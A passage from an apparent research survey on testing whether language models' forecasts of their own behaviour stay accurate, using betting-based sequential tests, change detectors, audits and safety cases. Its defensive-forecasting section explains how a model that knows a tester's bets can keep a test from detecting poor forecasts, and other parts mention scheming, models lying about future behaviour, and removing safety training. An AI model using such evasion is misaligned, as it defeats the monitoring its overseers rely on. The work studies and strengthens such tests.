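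The tester also needs the p-values to be independent, since the bets compound. *Testing randomness* (2019) states that they are. This holds because the order of the earlier values doesn't help predict where the next one will rank, though the raw values do. If a calibrated model's first PIT value is 0.95, the second will be lower 95% of the time, and a tester who saw the 0.95 could nearly double the capital by betting on a low rank. The bets may therefore depend only on earlier p-values. According to *Betting on Moments* (2026), a test that had to stay fair for someone who sees the raw data could never gain any capital.

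### Betting on every possible start time

The tester bets with a histogram of past p-values, in which each of B bins starts with a count of 1. The multiplier for a new p-value is B times its bin's share of the total count. With four bins and p-values of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, the first multiplier is 1. The top bin then holds 2 of the 5 counts, so the second multiplier is 4 × 2/5 = 1.6. The third p-value falls in a bin with 1 of the 6 counts, so its multiplier is 4 × 1/6 = 0.67.

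Farran's histogram follows an approach from *Plug-in martingales for testing exchangeability on-line* (2012). On satellite data in its original order, that approach raised the capital to 1.8 × 10^17, while an older betting method raised it to 560.

A tester who starts betting on the first day may lose most of the capital before anything changes, because a histogram of uniform values is never perfectly flat and betting on its bumps slowly loses money. The ideal time to start is the moment of the change, which the tester doesn't know. PITMonitor therefore divides one unit of capital among all possible start times, with a share of

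w_t = 1/(t(t+1))

for a start at outcome t. The shares are 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on, and they add up to 1. Every account uses the same multiplier e_t, so the tester can keep them all in a single total:

M_t = e_t × (M_{t−1} + w_t).

In the example, M is 0.5 after the first outcome, 1.6 × (0.5 + 1/6) = 1.07 after the second and 0.77 after the third.

The false-alarm bound follows from including the money the tester has not yet bet. After t outcomes this reserve is 1/(t+1), so the tester's total wealth is M_t + 1/(t+1). This total is a test martingale because it starts at 1 and every bet is fair under the null hypothesis. By Ville's inequality, it then has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. M_t is always smaller than the total, so the same limit applies to M_t, however long the monitor runs.

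### Results on simulated drift

Farran tested PITMonitor on FriedmanDrift, an artificial prediction task, using a neural network that forecast a normal distribution for each outcome. Each of 10,000 streams had 2,500 outcomes before the change and 2,500 after. The change was sudden in the first scenario and gradual in the second. In the third, it affected only part of the input space at first, then spread in two further steps. The table compares PITMonitor with the three best of seven standard detectors, all at their default settings. Delays are averages, measured in outcomes.

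| Detector | False alarms | Sudden: detected (delay) | Gradual: detected (delay) | Local: detected (delay) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PITMonitor | 3.8% | 96.2% (77) | 96.2% (189) | 96.2% (1,919) |
| ADWIN | 0.9% | 99.1% (27) | 99.1% (27) | 99.1% (115) |
| HDDM_A | 6.0% | 94.0% (60) | 94.0% (168) | 52.5% (2,032) |
| DDM | 9.2% | 90.8% (405) | 90.0% (666) | 22.0% (2,050) |

The other four detectors raised a false alarm in more than 90% of streams. Every detector stopped at its first alarm, so a stream with a false alarm could not count as a detection. PITMonitor's false alarm and detection rates add up to 100%, so it detected the change in every stream where it had not already raised a false alarm.

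ADWIN was better in every column. Its advantage may not last in a longer run, because its guarantee covers one window of data at a time and false alarms can accumulate. Farran also notes that detectors of this kind usually track error rates or average errors, so they could miss a model that becomes overconfident without becoming less accurate. PITMonitor estimates when the change happened, with an average error of 1.2 outcomes for sudden changes and 6.8 for gradual ones. In the third scenario the average error was 1,839 outcomes, because the method tends to pick the strongest phase of a change instead of its beginning.

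### Why late changes are hard to find

Evidence of a change weakens as new values join the ranking. If a model changes after 100 outcomes, half the values in the ranking will come from the changed model after another 100. Eventually the new values are ranked mostly against each other, and their ranks become uniform again. A weak change can go undetected if the capital hasn't reached 20 by then.

A long stable history slows this fading but makes the bets less responsive, because the old counts outnumber the new ones. Suppose the histogram has 100 bins, as in Farran's experiments, and after the change high p-values become more common, with a density that rises in a straight line from 0 to 2. The best possible bet would have an average multiplier of 1.33. By Farran's formula for an idealised case, the average multiplier 50 outcomes after the change is 1.07 if the history had 100 outcomes, but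 1.006 if it had 2,500.

The later accounts also start with very little money. To raise the alarm by itself, an account that opens at outcome t must grow by a factor of 20t(t+1), which is about 200,000 at outcome 100 and 125 million at outcome 2,500. Farran suggests using fewer bins or resetting the histogram periodically.

A tester can find late changes faster by accepting a weaker guarantee. *E-detectors* (2022) limits the average run length, which is the expected number of outcomes before a false alarm. In one version, the tester adds a full unit of capital before every outcome:

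M_t = e_t × (M_{t−1} + 1).

If nothing changes, the expected capital equals the amount the tester has put in. A tester who sets the alarm at 1,000 will therefore wait at least 1,000 outcomes on average for a false alarm. An account that opens at outcome 2,500 then needs to grow by a factor of 1,000 instead of 125 million, but a monitor that runs for years will probably raise several false alarms. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) describes the same trade-off, in which limiting the probability of ever raising a false alarm often slows detection.

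Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) apply this kind of guarantee to streams of text and images in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*. They compare each new item with a fixed sample collected before monitoring began. The guarantee is approximate and improves with sample size, but 30 items were enough in their experiments. A tester of self-forecasts could use the pre-release record as the sample. Because that record stays fixed, the evidence of a change would not fade.

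### After a change of weights or system prompt

PITMonitor detects changes in how forecasts relate to behaviour, so it doesn't flag a change in behaviour that the forecasts correctly anticipate. Suppose a developer has tested 300 forecasts of answer length and then edits the system prompt to ask for brief answers. If the model is given the new prompt when it makes its forecasts and lowers them by the right amount, the PIT distribution stays the same and PITMonitor has no change to detect. If the tester forgets to include the prompt, or the model doesn't adjust for it, the outcomes will fall low in their forecast distributions and the new PIT values will rank near the bottom.

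The developer knows when the prompt changed, and using that knowledge makes the test much faster. A new account opened at that moment, with a full unit of capital and an empty histogram, must grow by a factor of 20 to raise an alarm, whereas PITMonitor's account for the same moment would have to grow by a factor of 1.8 million. To keep the overall false-alarm rate at 5%, the tester can put half the capital into accounts for announced updates, split into shares of 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on, and leave the other half in PITMonitor to catch unannounced ones.

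A calibration test should run beside the monitor. For example, Gemini's overconfidence about its finished work in Kaddour and colleagues' study could continue for years without setting off PITMonitor, but a calibration test would quickly reject the forecasts. If the developer then corrected the overconfidence, PITMonitor might raise an alarm, because it does not distinguish improvement from deterioration. The calibration test cannot date a change, because its capital may have passed the threshold of 20 long before the change. If the tester raises both thresholds to 40, the chance that a calibrated and stable model sets off either alarm is at most 5%.

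An alarm can also have causes outside the model. Suppose a model's forecasts are too low for essays and too high for code. If users start asking for more essays, the PIT values will rise even though the model hasn't changed. The Helgoland temperature forecasts, which were biased only from January to June, would violate PITMonitor's null hypothesis every year. To avoid such alarms, the tester can draw requests from a fixed pool or keep a separate record for each kind of request.

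A change in the record may come from the grader rather than the system. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) checks for this by having the current grading model regularly re-score a fixed set of human-labelled answers. Since those answers never change, a shift in their scores must come from the grader. When Li replaced one grading model with another, the method correctly attributed the change to the grader in all 60 runs. A common alternative, which repeats an ordinary significance test on recent scores after each new score, raised false alarms on 75% of streams in which nothing had changed.

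A record of forecasts and outcomes may also stop applying when a developer changes a model's settings, for example by turning off reasoning to save money. Kaplan trained a small Qwen model on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. When the model reasoned before answering, its answers to questions about self-interest, oversight and harmful requests did not change noticeably until 90% of the training advice was harmful. With reasoning off, its answers shifted steadily as the harmful share rose.

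### Comparing the old and new models directly

A tester who still has the old model can look for changes in behaviour without any forecasts. Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, send each prompt to both models and score the two answers from 0 to 1, for example for toxicity. A small neural network φ, trained on earlier scores, looks for a pattern that separates the models. The capital is multiplied by

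(1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / e^ε,

where b and b′ are the old and new models' scores and ε is a tolerance for small changes. If the expected difference between φ(b) and φ(b′) is at most ε, the expected multiplier is at most (1 + ε)/e^ε, which never exceeds 1. The test therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever raising an alarm over a change within the tolerance.

Richter and colleagues trained away the safety behaviour of three open models, saving ten versions of each. With up to 2,000 prompts, the test detected almost 80% of changes even for the Llama 3 versions closest to the original. The test needs a score that captures the behaviour, and it may miss a change that appears only on rare inputs, such as a hidden trigger. It also cannot show whether self-forecasts are still accurate, because it would raise an alarm even if the forecasts had changed to match the behaviour.

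### Many behaviours at once

An update may affect only one behaviour. In Kaplan's experiments the change was concentrated in a few kinds of behaviour, and a single overall score would not have shown it. A tester can keep a separate capital for each behaviour, but then has to decide how to combine them.

*Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing* (Bharti, Pal and Sulam, 2026) compares four rules for testing whether all of k streams are behaving as intended. The standard rule, a Bonferroni correction, raises the threshold for each stream from 20 to 20k. With 20 behaviours the threshold is 400, so a single changed behaviour takes about twice as long to detect. The other three rules average the k capitals, multiply them, or average those two results. All four rules limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm.

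In simulations with 250 streams, the best rule depended on how many streams had changed. When 1% had changed, the Bonferroni and average rules were fastest, and the product had not raised an alarm after 1,000 steps because the unchanged streams kept its value low. When 75% had changed, the product was fastest, needing fewer than 50 steps. The half-and-half rule was close to the best in both cases. It did similarly well on a medical-image model tested on ten kinds of image, both when predictions were biased for most kinds and when they were biased only for colon endoscopy.

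The product is valid only if the streams are independent, so a tester who measures length, tone and refusal in the same replies should use the average. The same applies to a tester who uses several wordings of one request.

An alarm from a combined test means only that at least one behaviour has changed. To act on individual behaviours, a tester can instead limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of alarms that are false. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) warns that this can make late changes slow to detect, because the threshold rises over time.

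### Choosing the next test

Watching every behaviour equally is wasteful if most are fine. The adaptive audits described earlier avoid this, and Zhou, Vossler and colleagues use them to test two null hypotheses. The model's null is that performance meets a required level in every group above a certain size. The auditor's null is that the auditor's strategy will, within m observations, find a group below that level and then keep to such groups.

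An auditor could apply their method to self-forecasts by counting how often a reply's length falls inside the model's stated 90% range. Suppose the requirement is 85% coverage and the auditor bets on 60%. Each miss multiplies the capital by 0.40/0.15 = 2.67 and each hit by 0.60/0.85 = 0.71. If the auditor concentrates on poetry and coverage there is 60%, the capital will reach 20 times its starting value after about 16 replies. The auditor may need some time to discover that coverage is low on poetry, so the best-performing version of the test divides its capital among possible start times, as PITMonitor does.

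Passing the audit takes longer. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues prove that before observation m, no valid test can reject the auditor's null more often than the test's false-alarm rate, because the auditor might still find a weakness. If m is 50 and the auditor bets on 95% coverage from then on, each hit multiplies the capital by 0.95/0.85, or about 1.12, so the model needs at least 27 hits after observation 50 to pass.

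A pass shows only that this auditor found no weakness. In experiments, auditors with fixed sampling plans often passed models that had been deliberately damaged. A pass supports a claim about all groups only if the auditor would eventually find any weak group that exists. The adaptive auditor came close to doing this on a system that extracted information from clinical notes. Accuracy ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories, and the auditor sampled the weaker categories much more often (rank correlation −0.84) without being told which they were.

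### Forecasts that follow the behaviour

How often a tester needs to check depends on whether a model's self-forecasts change along with its behaviour. Kaplan argues that asking a model cannot detect drift, because its self-description comes from the same parameters that have changed. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) found in *Introspective Coupling* that this shared origin can help.

Researchers trained Qwen3-8B to predict how its answer would change if part of the prompt, such as a hint that the answer is A, were removed. The training labels always described the original model, and a second training objective kept the model's behaviour close to the original. The behaviour still drifted somewhat, so some labels became out of date. Yet the trained model's predictions fitted its new behaviour better than the original behaviour in the labels. Where the two behaviours differed, the predictions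 were closer to the new one 79% of the time for hints, 82% for moral judgements of Reddit posts and 63% for refusals.

When Guo and colleagues removed the second objective, the behaviour drifted further and the predictions fitted the old behaviour better. In another experiment, they varied the share of labels that agreed with the model's current behaviour. The effect appeared when at least 70% agreed but not at 60%. Agreement can't fully explain the effect, though, because high learning rates moved the model far from its original behaviour and made the effect stronger. The effect was also absent when training could make only limited changes to the weights.

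The predictions also followed changes in behaviour caused by other training. The researchers taught a model answers to nonsense questions about invented sciences, without any explanations. The model then predicted with 90.5% accuracy how a hint would affect its answers to these questions. A model without this training could predict the new behaviour only at chance level. Predictions also shifted with behaviour after training on ordinary conversations, warm replies, web text or direct refusals.

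This result is encouraging for developers who want self-forecasts to stay accurate after updates. But the extra training ran at the same time as the explanation training, so the result doesn't show that forecasts stay accurate when a developer updates the model months later. Binder and colleagues' experiment is closer to that situation, because they changed GPT-4o's behaviour after it had learned to predict itself. Its forecasts only partly followed the change.

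When a model's forecasts partly track a change in its behaviour, they contain fewer errors, but the remaining errors are harder to detect. Suppose a model gives each forecast a 95% chance of being right, and 95% of them are right until an update changes its behaviour on 20% of prompts. If its forecasts don't change, their accuracy falls to about 76%, and a tester who makes the best bet will detect the problem after about 15 forecasts. If the forecasts are right on 79% of the changed prompts, their accuracy falls to about 92%, but the tester needs about 330 forecasts to detect the problem.

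## When the forecaster knows the test or controls the outcome

A tester's capital can stay low even if the forecasts are poor. A forecaster that knows how the tester will bet can choose probabilities at which the bet cannot win, even if it knows nothing about the events. A forecaster that controls the outcome can make its forecast come true.

*The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) proved that a forecaster with coherent beliefs expects to be well calibrated. *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* (Oakes, 1985) showed that, whatever the forecaster's beliefs, this expectation will be wrong for some sequences of events, because the true probabilities might depend on the forecasts. In an example from Dawid, it rains whenever the forecast chance of rain is below 50% and stays dry otherwise, so every forecast misses by at least 50 points.

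Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, showed that a forecaster that chooses its forecasts partly at random can get arbitrarily close to calibration on any sequence, as long as the outcome cannot depend on the latest random choice. Their survey, *Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 2011), explains why. If an opponent had to announce in advance how it would generate the outcomes, the forecaster could work out the true probability each time and state it. In a finite game where one side's gain is the other's loss and both may randomise, it makes no difference who announces a strategy first, so the forecaster must have a randomised strategy that does just as well without the announcement.

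The survey also describes a more general result by Alvaro Sandroni, which covers any test that reaches a verdict after a finite number of outcomes and rarely rejects true probabilities. A betting test with a fixed maximum length and a 5% false-alarm rate meets both conditions, so some ignorant forecaster can pass it at least 95% of the time on every possible sequence.

### Choosing a forecast the bet cannot beat

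Sandroni's theorem does not provide a practical recipe, but Vovk, Takemura and Shafer (2005), in *Defensive Forecasting*, do. Before each forecast, the tester announces a stake S(p) for every forecast p that the forecaster might give. The capital then changes from K to

K + S(p)(y − p),

where y is 1 for a refusal and 0 for an answer. A positive stake is a bet that the model will refuse. If S is continuous, meaning that a small change in the forecast never makes the stake jump, the forecaster can always prevent a gain:

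- If S(p) is zero for some p, it forecasts that p, and the capital cannot change.
- If S(p) is positive for every p, it forecasts 100%. Then y − p is 0 or −1, so the tester cannot gain.
- If S(p) is negative for every p, it forecasts 0%. Then y − p is 0 or 1, and the tester again cannot gain.

A continuous function must pass through zero to change sign, so there are no other cases. The proof uses no assumption about how the outcomes arise.

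In the earlier example of isotonic regression, the tester bet on about 26% for any forecast from 20% to 50% after the pilot run.

| Forecast of refusal | Tester's bet | Multiplier if the model refuses | Multiplier if it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 26% | 1.28 | 0.93 |
| 26% | 26% | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 26% | 0.51 | 1.49 |

The tester bets on refusal when the forecast is 20% and against it when the forecast is 50%. At 26%, the forecast equals the tester's own probability, so the tester doesn't bet. A forecaster can therefore forecast 26% without reading the next request, even if it is for malware, and the tester's capital will stay the same. It can repeat this for every request until the tester changes the bets.

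If the tester's probability does not depend on the forecast, the forecaster can simply copy it. Against a tester who bets on the refusal rate so far, for example, the forecaster states that rate. Perdomo and Recht (2025), in *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting*, describe the method as correcting past errors instead of seeing ahead. In their simplest example, the forecaster predicts that the last outcome will happen again. After T outcomes, its average forecast is within 1/T of the average outcome. A model that alternated between refusing and answering would make almost every such forecast wrong, yet a comparison of the averages would find no fault. (A tester who bet on the individual forecasts would reject them at the first error, because they are all 0% or 100%.)

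The same defence works for forecasts of answer length. *Predictions as statements and decisions* (Vovk, 2006) gives a version for forecasts of whole distributions, in which the tester's capital never increases if the tester discloses each bet in advance.

### Could a model do this?

A forecaster can use this defence only if it knows the current bet. In most of the tests described so far, the bet depends on earlier forecasts and outcomes, and a model that makes each forecast in a fresh context has no record of them.

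That missing record makes a large difference. Suppose the tester puts half the capital on 80% and half on 20%, as in the refusal game, and the model must state eight forecasts before it learns any outcome. Whatever forecasts it gives, the capital will pass 20 after either eight refusals or eight answers. If every forecast is 50%, the capital reaches 21.5 in both cases. Higher forecasts lower the capital after eight refusals but raise it after eight answers. A forecaster that sees each outcome before its next forecast can keep the capital below 20 in both cases.

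A fresh context is not complete protection, however. If a published protocol always bets on 80%, a model that has learned this in training can forecast 80% every time, and the capital will never move. An agent that keeps notes between tasks may also have the record it needs. The developer could also place a program between the model and the tester to adjust each forecast using the latest results. This may be a good way to recalibrate a model, but the tester then learns little about how well the model itself predicts its behaviour. The tester can prevent such adjustments by collecting all the forecasts before releasing any results.

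Keeping the bets secret also helps, but only somewhat. As Foster and Vohra note in their survey, a forecaster can treat a secret test as a random choice among known ones, and Sandroni's theorem covers such mixtures too. But the theorem shows only that a suitable strategy exists, and that strategy may be hard to compute. The survey describes a test by Lance Fortnow and Vohra that runs quickly but that an ignorant forecaster could pass only by factoring large numbers. A model would also have to guess which bets are likely, which is difficult if the tester learns them from a private pilot run.

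Bets that jump as the forecast changes give weaker protection. Suppose the tester bets as if the chance of a refusal were 60% when the forecast is below 50%, and 40% otherwise. The stake changes sign without passing through zero, so the tester can win something whatever the forecast. But *Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting* (Vovk, 2007) shows that a forecaster can handle such bets by randomising. Here it could toss a coin to choose between forecasts of 49.9% and 50.1%. Whether the model then refused or answered, the tester's capital would be multiplied by about 1.20 or 0.80 with equal probability. The average multiplier is 1.0004, and it would be closer to 1 if the two forecasts were closer to 50%. Since models usually choose their words partly at random, they could in principle randomise their forecasts in this way.

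### Tests that require information

Calibration tests are open to this defence because a forecaster can avoid losing without distinguishing between requests, like Forecaster A in the earlier refusal example. A tester can require informative forecasts by using the earlier comparison with an outside forecaster, in which the capital grows only when the self-forecasts have smaller errors than the outsider's. A model that copies the outsider then gains nothing. It could still beat a badly calibrated outsider by correcting the outsider's errors, so the tester should recalibrate the outsider first.

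The tester can also base bets on the text of the request. A model that knows these bets can still copy them, but its forecasts will then be as informative as the tester's. The test would no longer measure self-knowledge, but the forecasts would be useful.

Theorists have also studied tests that use what a forecaster would have predicted if events had gone differently. Olszewski and Sandroni (2008) show in *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests* that ignorant forecasters can pass a test unless it uses these hypothetical forecasts. Human experts can rarely supply them, but a tester can copy a model and give each copy a different invented record. If one copy sees ten refusals and another sees ten answers, a model that knows it will refuse a malware request should give nearly the same forecast for that request in both cases, while a defensive forecaster's forecasts would follow the record.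 This check is useful for agents with memory, although a model can reasonably adjust its forecast somewhat to the record when a request is borderline.

### Forecasts that come true because the model made them

Unlike a weather forecaster, a model can affect the outcome it predicts. For example, it can refuse a request because it said it would. Forecasts that change the outcome are called performative. *Predicting Own Action* (Oka, Todo and colleagues, 2014) studies a human version of this problem, in which crowdsourcing workers are paid for predicting their own actions.

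A model with complete control over the outcome can forecast 0% or 100% for each request and then act accordingly. Its Brier score will be 0, it will pass any calibration test, and it will beat an outsider who has not seen its forecasts. None of the tests above can detect this, because the forecasts are accurate and informative. They fail only to show that the model knew what it would have done if it hadn't made a forecast.

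Partial control is more complicated. Let f(p) be the probability of refusal after a forecast of p. A forecast is a fixed point if f(p) = p, so that it is correct once the model has made it. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, uses the formula

f(p) = αp + (1 − α)r,

where r is the probability without any influence from the forecast and α is the strength of that influence. Suppose a model would refuse a borderline request 30% of the time, but when it can see its own forecast, it moves halfway towards it. Then α is 0.5 and f(p) = 0.5p + 0.15.

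| Forecast | Refusal rate after the forecast | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 15% | 0.15 |
| 30% | 30% | 0.21 |
| 60% | 45% | 0.27 |
| 100% | 65% | 0.35 |

The only fixed point is 30%, but the model gets the best score by wrongly forecasting 0%, because a low forecast makes refusals rarer and rare events are easier to predict. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating its true probability when forecasts have no influence on the outcome. Chan proves that with this kind of influence, no strictly proper rule (one where, without influence, only the true probability gets the best expected score) makes the honest forecast optimal unless r is 50%.

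*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) finds the same problem much more generally. For yes/no forecasts, it shows how to design a scoring rule under which the best-scoring forecast is as close to correct as the tester wants, provided the tester can put a limit on the forecast's influence. But the penalty for an error must then be vastly larger at some probabilities than at others. With three or more outcomes, such as an answer, a partial refusal and a full refusal, no scoring rule can guarantee this accuracy.

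A calibration test would detect the false forecast of 0% at the first refusal, so it is worth running one even when a developer trains or selects a model by its Brier score.

### Several correct forecasts

Sometimes more than one forecast would come true. Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of a newspaper's AI that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, while readers decide from the forecast whether to withdraw their money. The probability of a run is

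f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9),

so forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all correct. If the same curve described a model's refusals, it could truthfully forecast that it would refuse 10% of borderline requests or 90% of them. A calibration test would pass either forecast, and both have an expected Brier score of 0.09, compared with 0.24 for a forecast of 60%. The score rewards the model for picking an extreme but is indifferent between a model that nearly always refuses and one that rarely does.

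Repeated correction also leads to one of the extremes. If the model forecasts a refusal rate of 50%, the actual rate is 47.6%. The developer then changes the forecast to 47.6%, which lowers the rate again, and the process ends at 10%. From a starting forecast of 65%, it ends at 90%. Fine-tuning that changes its own target could behave similarly, with the final behaviour depending on where training began.

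If f is continuous, it has at least one fixed point, for the same reason that a defensive forecaster can always find a safe forecast. The difference f(p) − p is at least zero at p = 0 and at most zero at p = 1, so by continuity it must be zero somewhere in between or at an endpoint. A model that did the opposite of whatever it forecast, like the weather in Dawid's example, would have a discontinuous f and no fixed point. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) shows that accurate prediction is always possible in a wide class of such problems, however the forecasts affect events, but that the resulting forecasts are often undesirable. A developer therefore has to decide which behaviour is acceptable separately from whether the forecast is accurate.

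### More predictable or better informed

The tester can measure the influence of forecasts by planting false ones. Each run includes a note in the model's context with its supposed forecast of the chance of refusal, which is 10% in half the runs and 90% in the other half. In the example where the model moves halfway towards its forecast, it would refuse 20% of the time after the 10% note and 60% of the time after the 90% note. Dividing this 40-point difference by the 80-point difference between the forecasts gives the influence of 0.5. If the two refusal rates are the same, the forecasts have no detectable influence of this kind.

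A fresh context removes this influence but not that of training. If a developer rewards a model for accurate self-forecasts and the same training can change its behaviour, the model may earn more reward by becoming easier to predict. For example, if a model refuses 40% of borderline requests, apparently at random, its best expected Brier score on them is 0.24. If training makes it refuse 95% of them, a constant forecast of 95% scores about 0.05, even though the model has learned nothing about which requests it will refuse.

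An outside forecaster helps to separate the two effects. If the outsider can also use the new refusal rate, its score will improve by the same amount, so the self-forecasts will gain no advantage over it. Blandfort and Pawar made a similar correction when Llama's behaviour became more like that of other models. A more direct test is to keep a copy of the model from before the training and have the trained model forecast the copy's behaviour. An improvement cannot then come from a change in the behaviour, because the copy has not changed. But the trained model might predict its own behaviour well and still fail this test, because the copy is a different model.

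A developer may value predictability for its own sake and prefer a model that states what it will do and then does it. A test of whether such a model keeps to its stated plans should let it see its forecast. The result would not show how the model behaves when nobody has asked it for a forecast.

### Can an agent predict a choice it is still making?

Philosophers disagree about whether a person who is deciding what to do can also assign probabilities to the options. Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, argues that such probabilities have no use in the decision. Suppose you prefer tea to coffee and someone offers you a bet that pays $1 if you choose tea. You can buy the bet at any price below $1, choose tea and make a profit. If your probability equals the highest price you would pay, you must be certain that you will choose tea. Coffee is then no longer a real possibility,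 so there is nothing left to decide. Levi accepts that people could have such probabilities without contradiction, but thinks they should not use them to weigh their options.

Hájek (2016), in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, replies that the price of a bet is a bad measure of belief when the bet affects the outcome. He is confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but would be much less confident if he stood to win a million dollars by doing so. He also denies that being certain of what you will do leaves you no choice, since someone who is certain they will order red wine can still order white. He adds that people have plenty of evidence about their own choices, including what they chose before and which way they are leaning. He also discusses Brian Skyrms's theory that deliberation consists largely of revising the probabilities of one's own choices, with each option becoming more probable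 as it starts to look better than the alternatives.

Others think both sides have missed something. Vavova's *Deliberation and Prediction* (2016) argues that Hájek overlooks the most plausible version of Levi's view. Liu and Price's *Heart of DARCness* defends a core of Levi's view and traces part of the dispute to terminology.

The disagreement matters less for self-forecasts if the tester separates the forecast from the action. Levi agrees that people can assign probabilities to their own actions when they are not deliberating about them. A model that makes a forecast in one conversation has no control over the reply in another, so it is closer to an observer. Hájek's objection about bets also no longer applies, because a reward for an accurate forecast cannot affect a reply from a run that has no access to the forecast.

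The forecast is not fully separate from the decision if the model answers the forecasting question by making the decision. When asked whether it would refuse, the model may consider whether it should refuse and report its conclusion. This gives an accurate forecast when every run reaches the same conclusion, but a model that refuses 30% of the time would tend to report 0% or 100%. This could be one reason so many self-forecasts in Blandfort and Pawar's study were exactly 0%. A tester can discourage the model from forecasting this way by asking how many of 100 separate runs would end in refusal, but Blandfort and Pawar's direct question already had nearly that form.

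An agent that forecasts its own success during a task may partly control the outcome. Hathidara's agent chose an action and stated its confidence at the same step, so its confidence could have influenced what it did next. But it was forecasting success, which also depended on things it could not choose. The separate forecasting agent in Kaddour and colleagues' study had much of the same evidence as the agent doing the work, but it had no control over the remaining steps unless that agent saw its forecast.

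## Whether accurate self-forecasts would support a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The British nuclear industry formally adopted the method in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), and it has since spread to aircraft, cars and healthcare. Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include safety cases in their safety frameworks for AI. A safety case starts with a claim about the whole system and divides it into smaller claims until evidence can support each one. Each step also needs an argument for why the evidence supports the claim.

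Suppose an online shop wants an AI agent to handle refund requests. A separate copy of the model first reads each request and forecasts the probability that the agent will pay a refund against company policy. If the forecast is above 1%, the request goes to an employee. The agent never sees the forecast, because it might act to make it come true. A small safety case could look like this:

- The agent is safe enough to handle refunds for this shop, because errors are cheap and rare and staff can stop the agent.
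  - No error costs more than $200. Evidence: tests of a limit in the payment system.
  - Employees stop improper refunds among the requests they receive. Evidence: a trial with planted cases.
  - At most 1 in 1,000 of the requests that the agent handles alone ends in an improper refund. Evidence: a sequential test on requests with forecasts of 1% or less.
  - Staff would notice if this rate rose and could switch the agent off. Evidence: continued testing and a practice shutdown.

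The self-forecasts determine which requests the agent handles alone, so they matter most to the third claim. But the test of that claim does not require the forecasts to be calibrated or to come from self-knowledge, because it only counts improper refunds among the requests the agent handles alone.

Feakins and colleagues object that many safety cases for AI rely on tests shortly before release, so they show only that the developer found nothing wrong. Aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, and test flights are only part of the evidence. By this standard, a tested forecast can supplement the $200 limit but can't replace it.

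Self-forecasts are weakest as evidence against scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend. Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, break this risk into three factors:

P(scheming causes an unacceptable outcome) = P(the AI can scheme) × P(it will scheme, if it can) × P(unacceptable outcome, if it schemes).

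A self-forecast would mainly inform the second factor, but Balesni and colleagues considered the science of alignment too immature to support a core argument there. They relied instead on arguments that the model cannot scheme, that it could not cause serious harm if it did, or that outside controls would stop it. Google DeepMind made the first argument for its Gemini models in *Evaluating frontier models for stealth and situational awareness*. A scheming model would also have a reason to lie about its future behaviour. The refund example is easier because it mainly concerns ordinary mistakes.

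### Sending risky requests to a person

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) argues that predictability is a safety property and that developers should prioritize it over performance. In one of its examples, six self-driving systems perform equally well on average. One system's failures depend mostly on how winding the road is, while another's follow no obvious pattern. The first system is more useful because its owner can keep it off winding roads. The paper calls the conditions in which a system should work well its validity envelope. An unreliable system can therefore be safe to use if someone can predict where it will fail and avoid those cases.

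The shop does this by sending risky requests to employees. Suppose the agent would pay 100 improper refunds if it handled 10,000 requests alone. If employees take the 500 requests with the highest forecasts, and these include 80 of the 100, then 20 remain among the agent's 9,500 requests and its error rate falls from 1% to 0.21%. To meet the target of 1 in 1,000, the 500 would have to include at least 91 of the 100.

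Calibration alone would not help here. If a calibrated model forecast 1% for every request, the shop could only pick 500 requests at random, and the error rate would stay at 1%. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* similarly concedes that a system that always produces the worst possible outcome is perfectly predictable. A forecast reduces harm only if someone acts on it and the action works. If employees miss a fifth of the improper refunds they receive, 16 of the 80 will still go through.

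The shop also has to choose the cutoff. *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) describes a method that assumes each cutoff is unsafe until the evidence rejects that assumption. Employees would at first check every decision the agent proposes, and the tester would keep a separate capital for each possible cutoff. An improper refund below the cutoff reduces its capital, a correct decision below it increases the capital slightly, and a request above it leaves the capital unchanged. The agent may act alone below a cutoff only once that cutoff's capital reaches a set threshold. With ten possible cutoffs, a threshold of 200 for each keeps the chance of ever approving an unsafe one to at most 5%. *When Should an AI Workflow Release?* (2026) applies the same principle to deciding when a system that generates and checks answers may release one.

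The evidence so far does not suggest that self-forecasts could meet a target of 1 in 1,000. The models in Gondil's refusal study were wrong 1.7% to 24% of the time even when they were most confident. An outside predictor could also do the sorting, and in Blandfort and Pawar's study an outside analyst forecast the models' behaviour better than the models did. The shop should therefore test both and use the one that leaves fewer improper refunds below the cutoff.

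### Situations that are too costly to stage

A developer can't run an agent on a real power grid to see whether it would cause damage, and a convincing simulation may take months to build. Asking the model what it would do takes almost no effort. The developer could describe thousands of situations and then build realistic tests only for the few with the highest forecasts of harm. For this purpose, the forecasts would only need to rank the situations roughly correctly. A forecast of a 30% chance of sabotage would also be a good reason to investigate.

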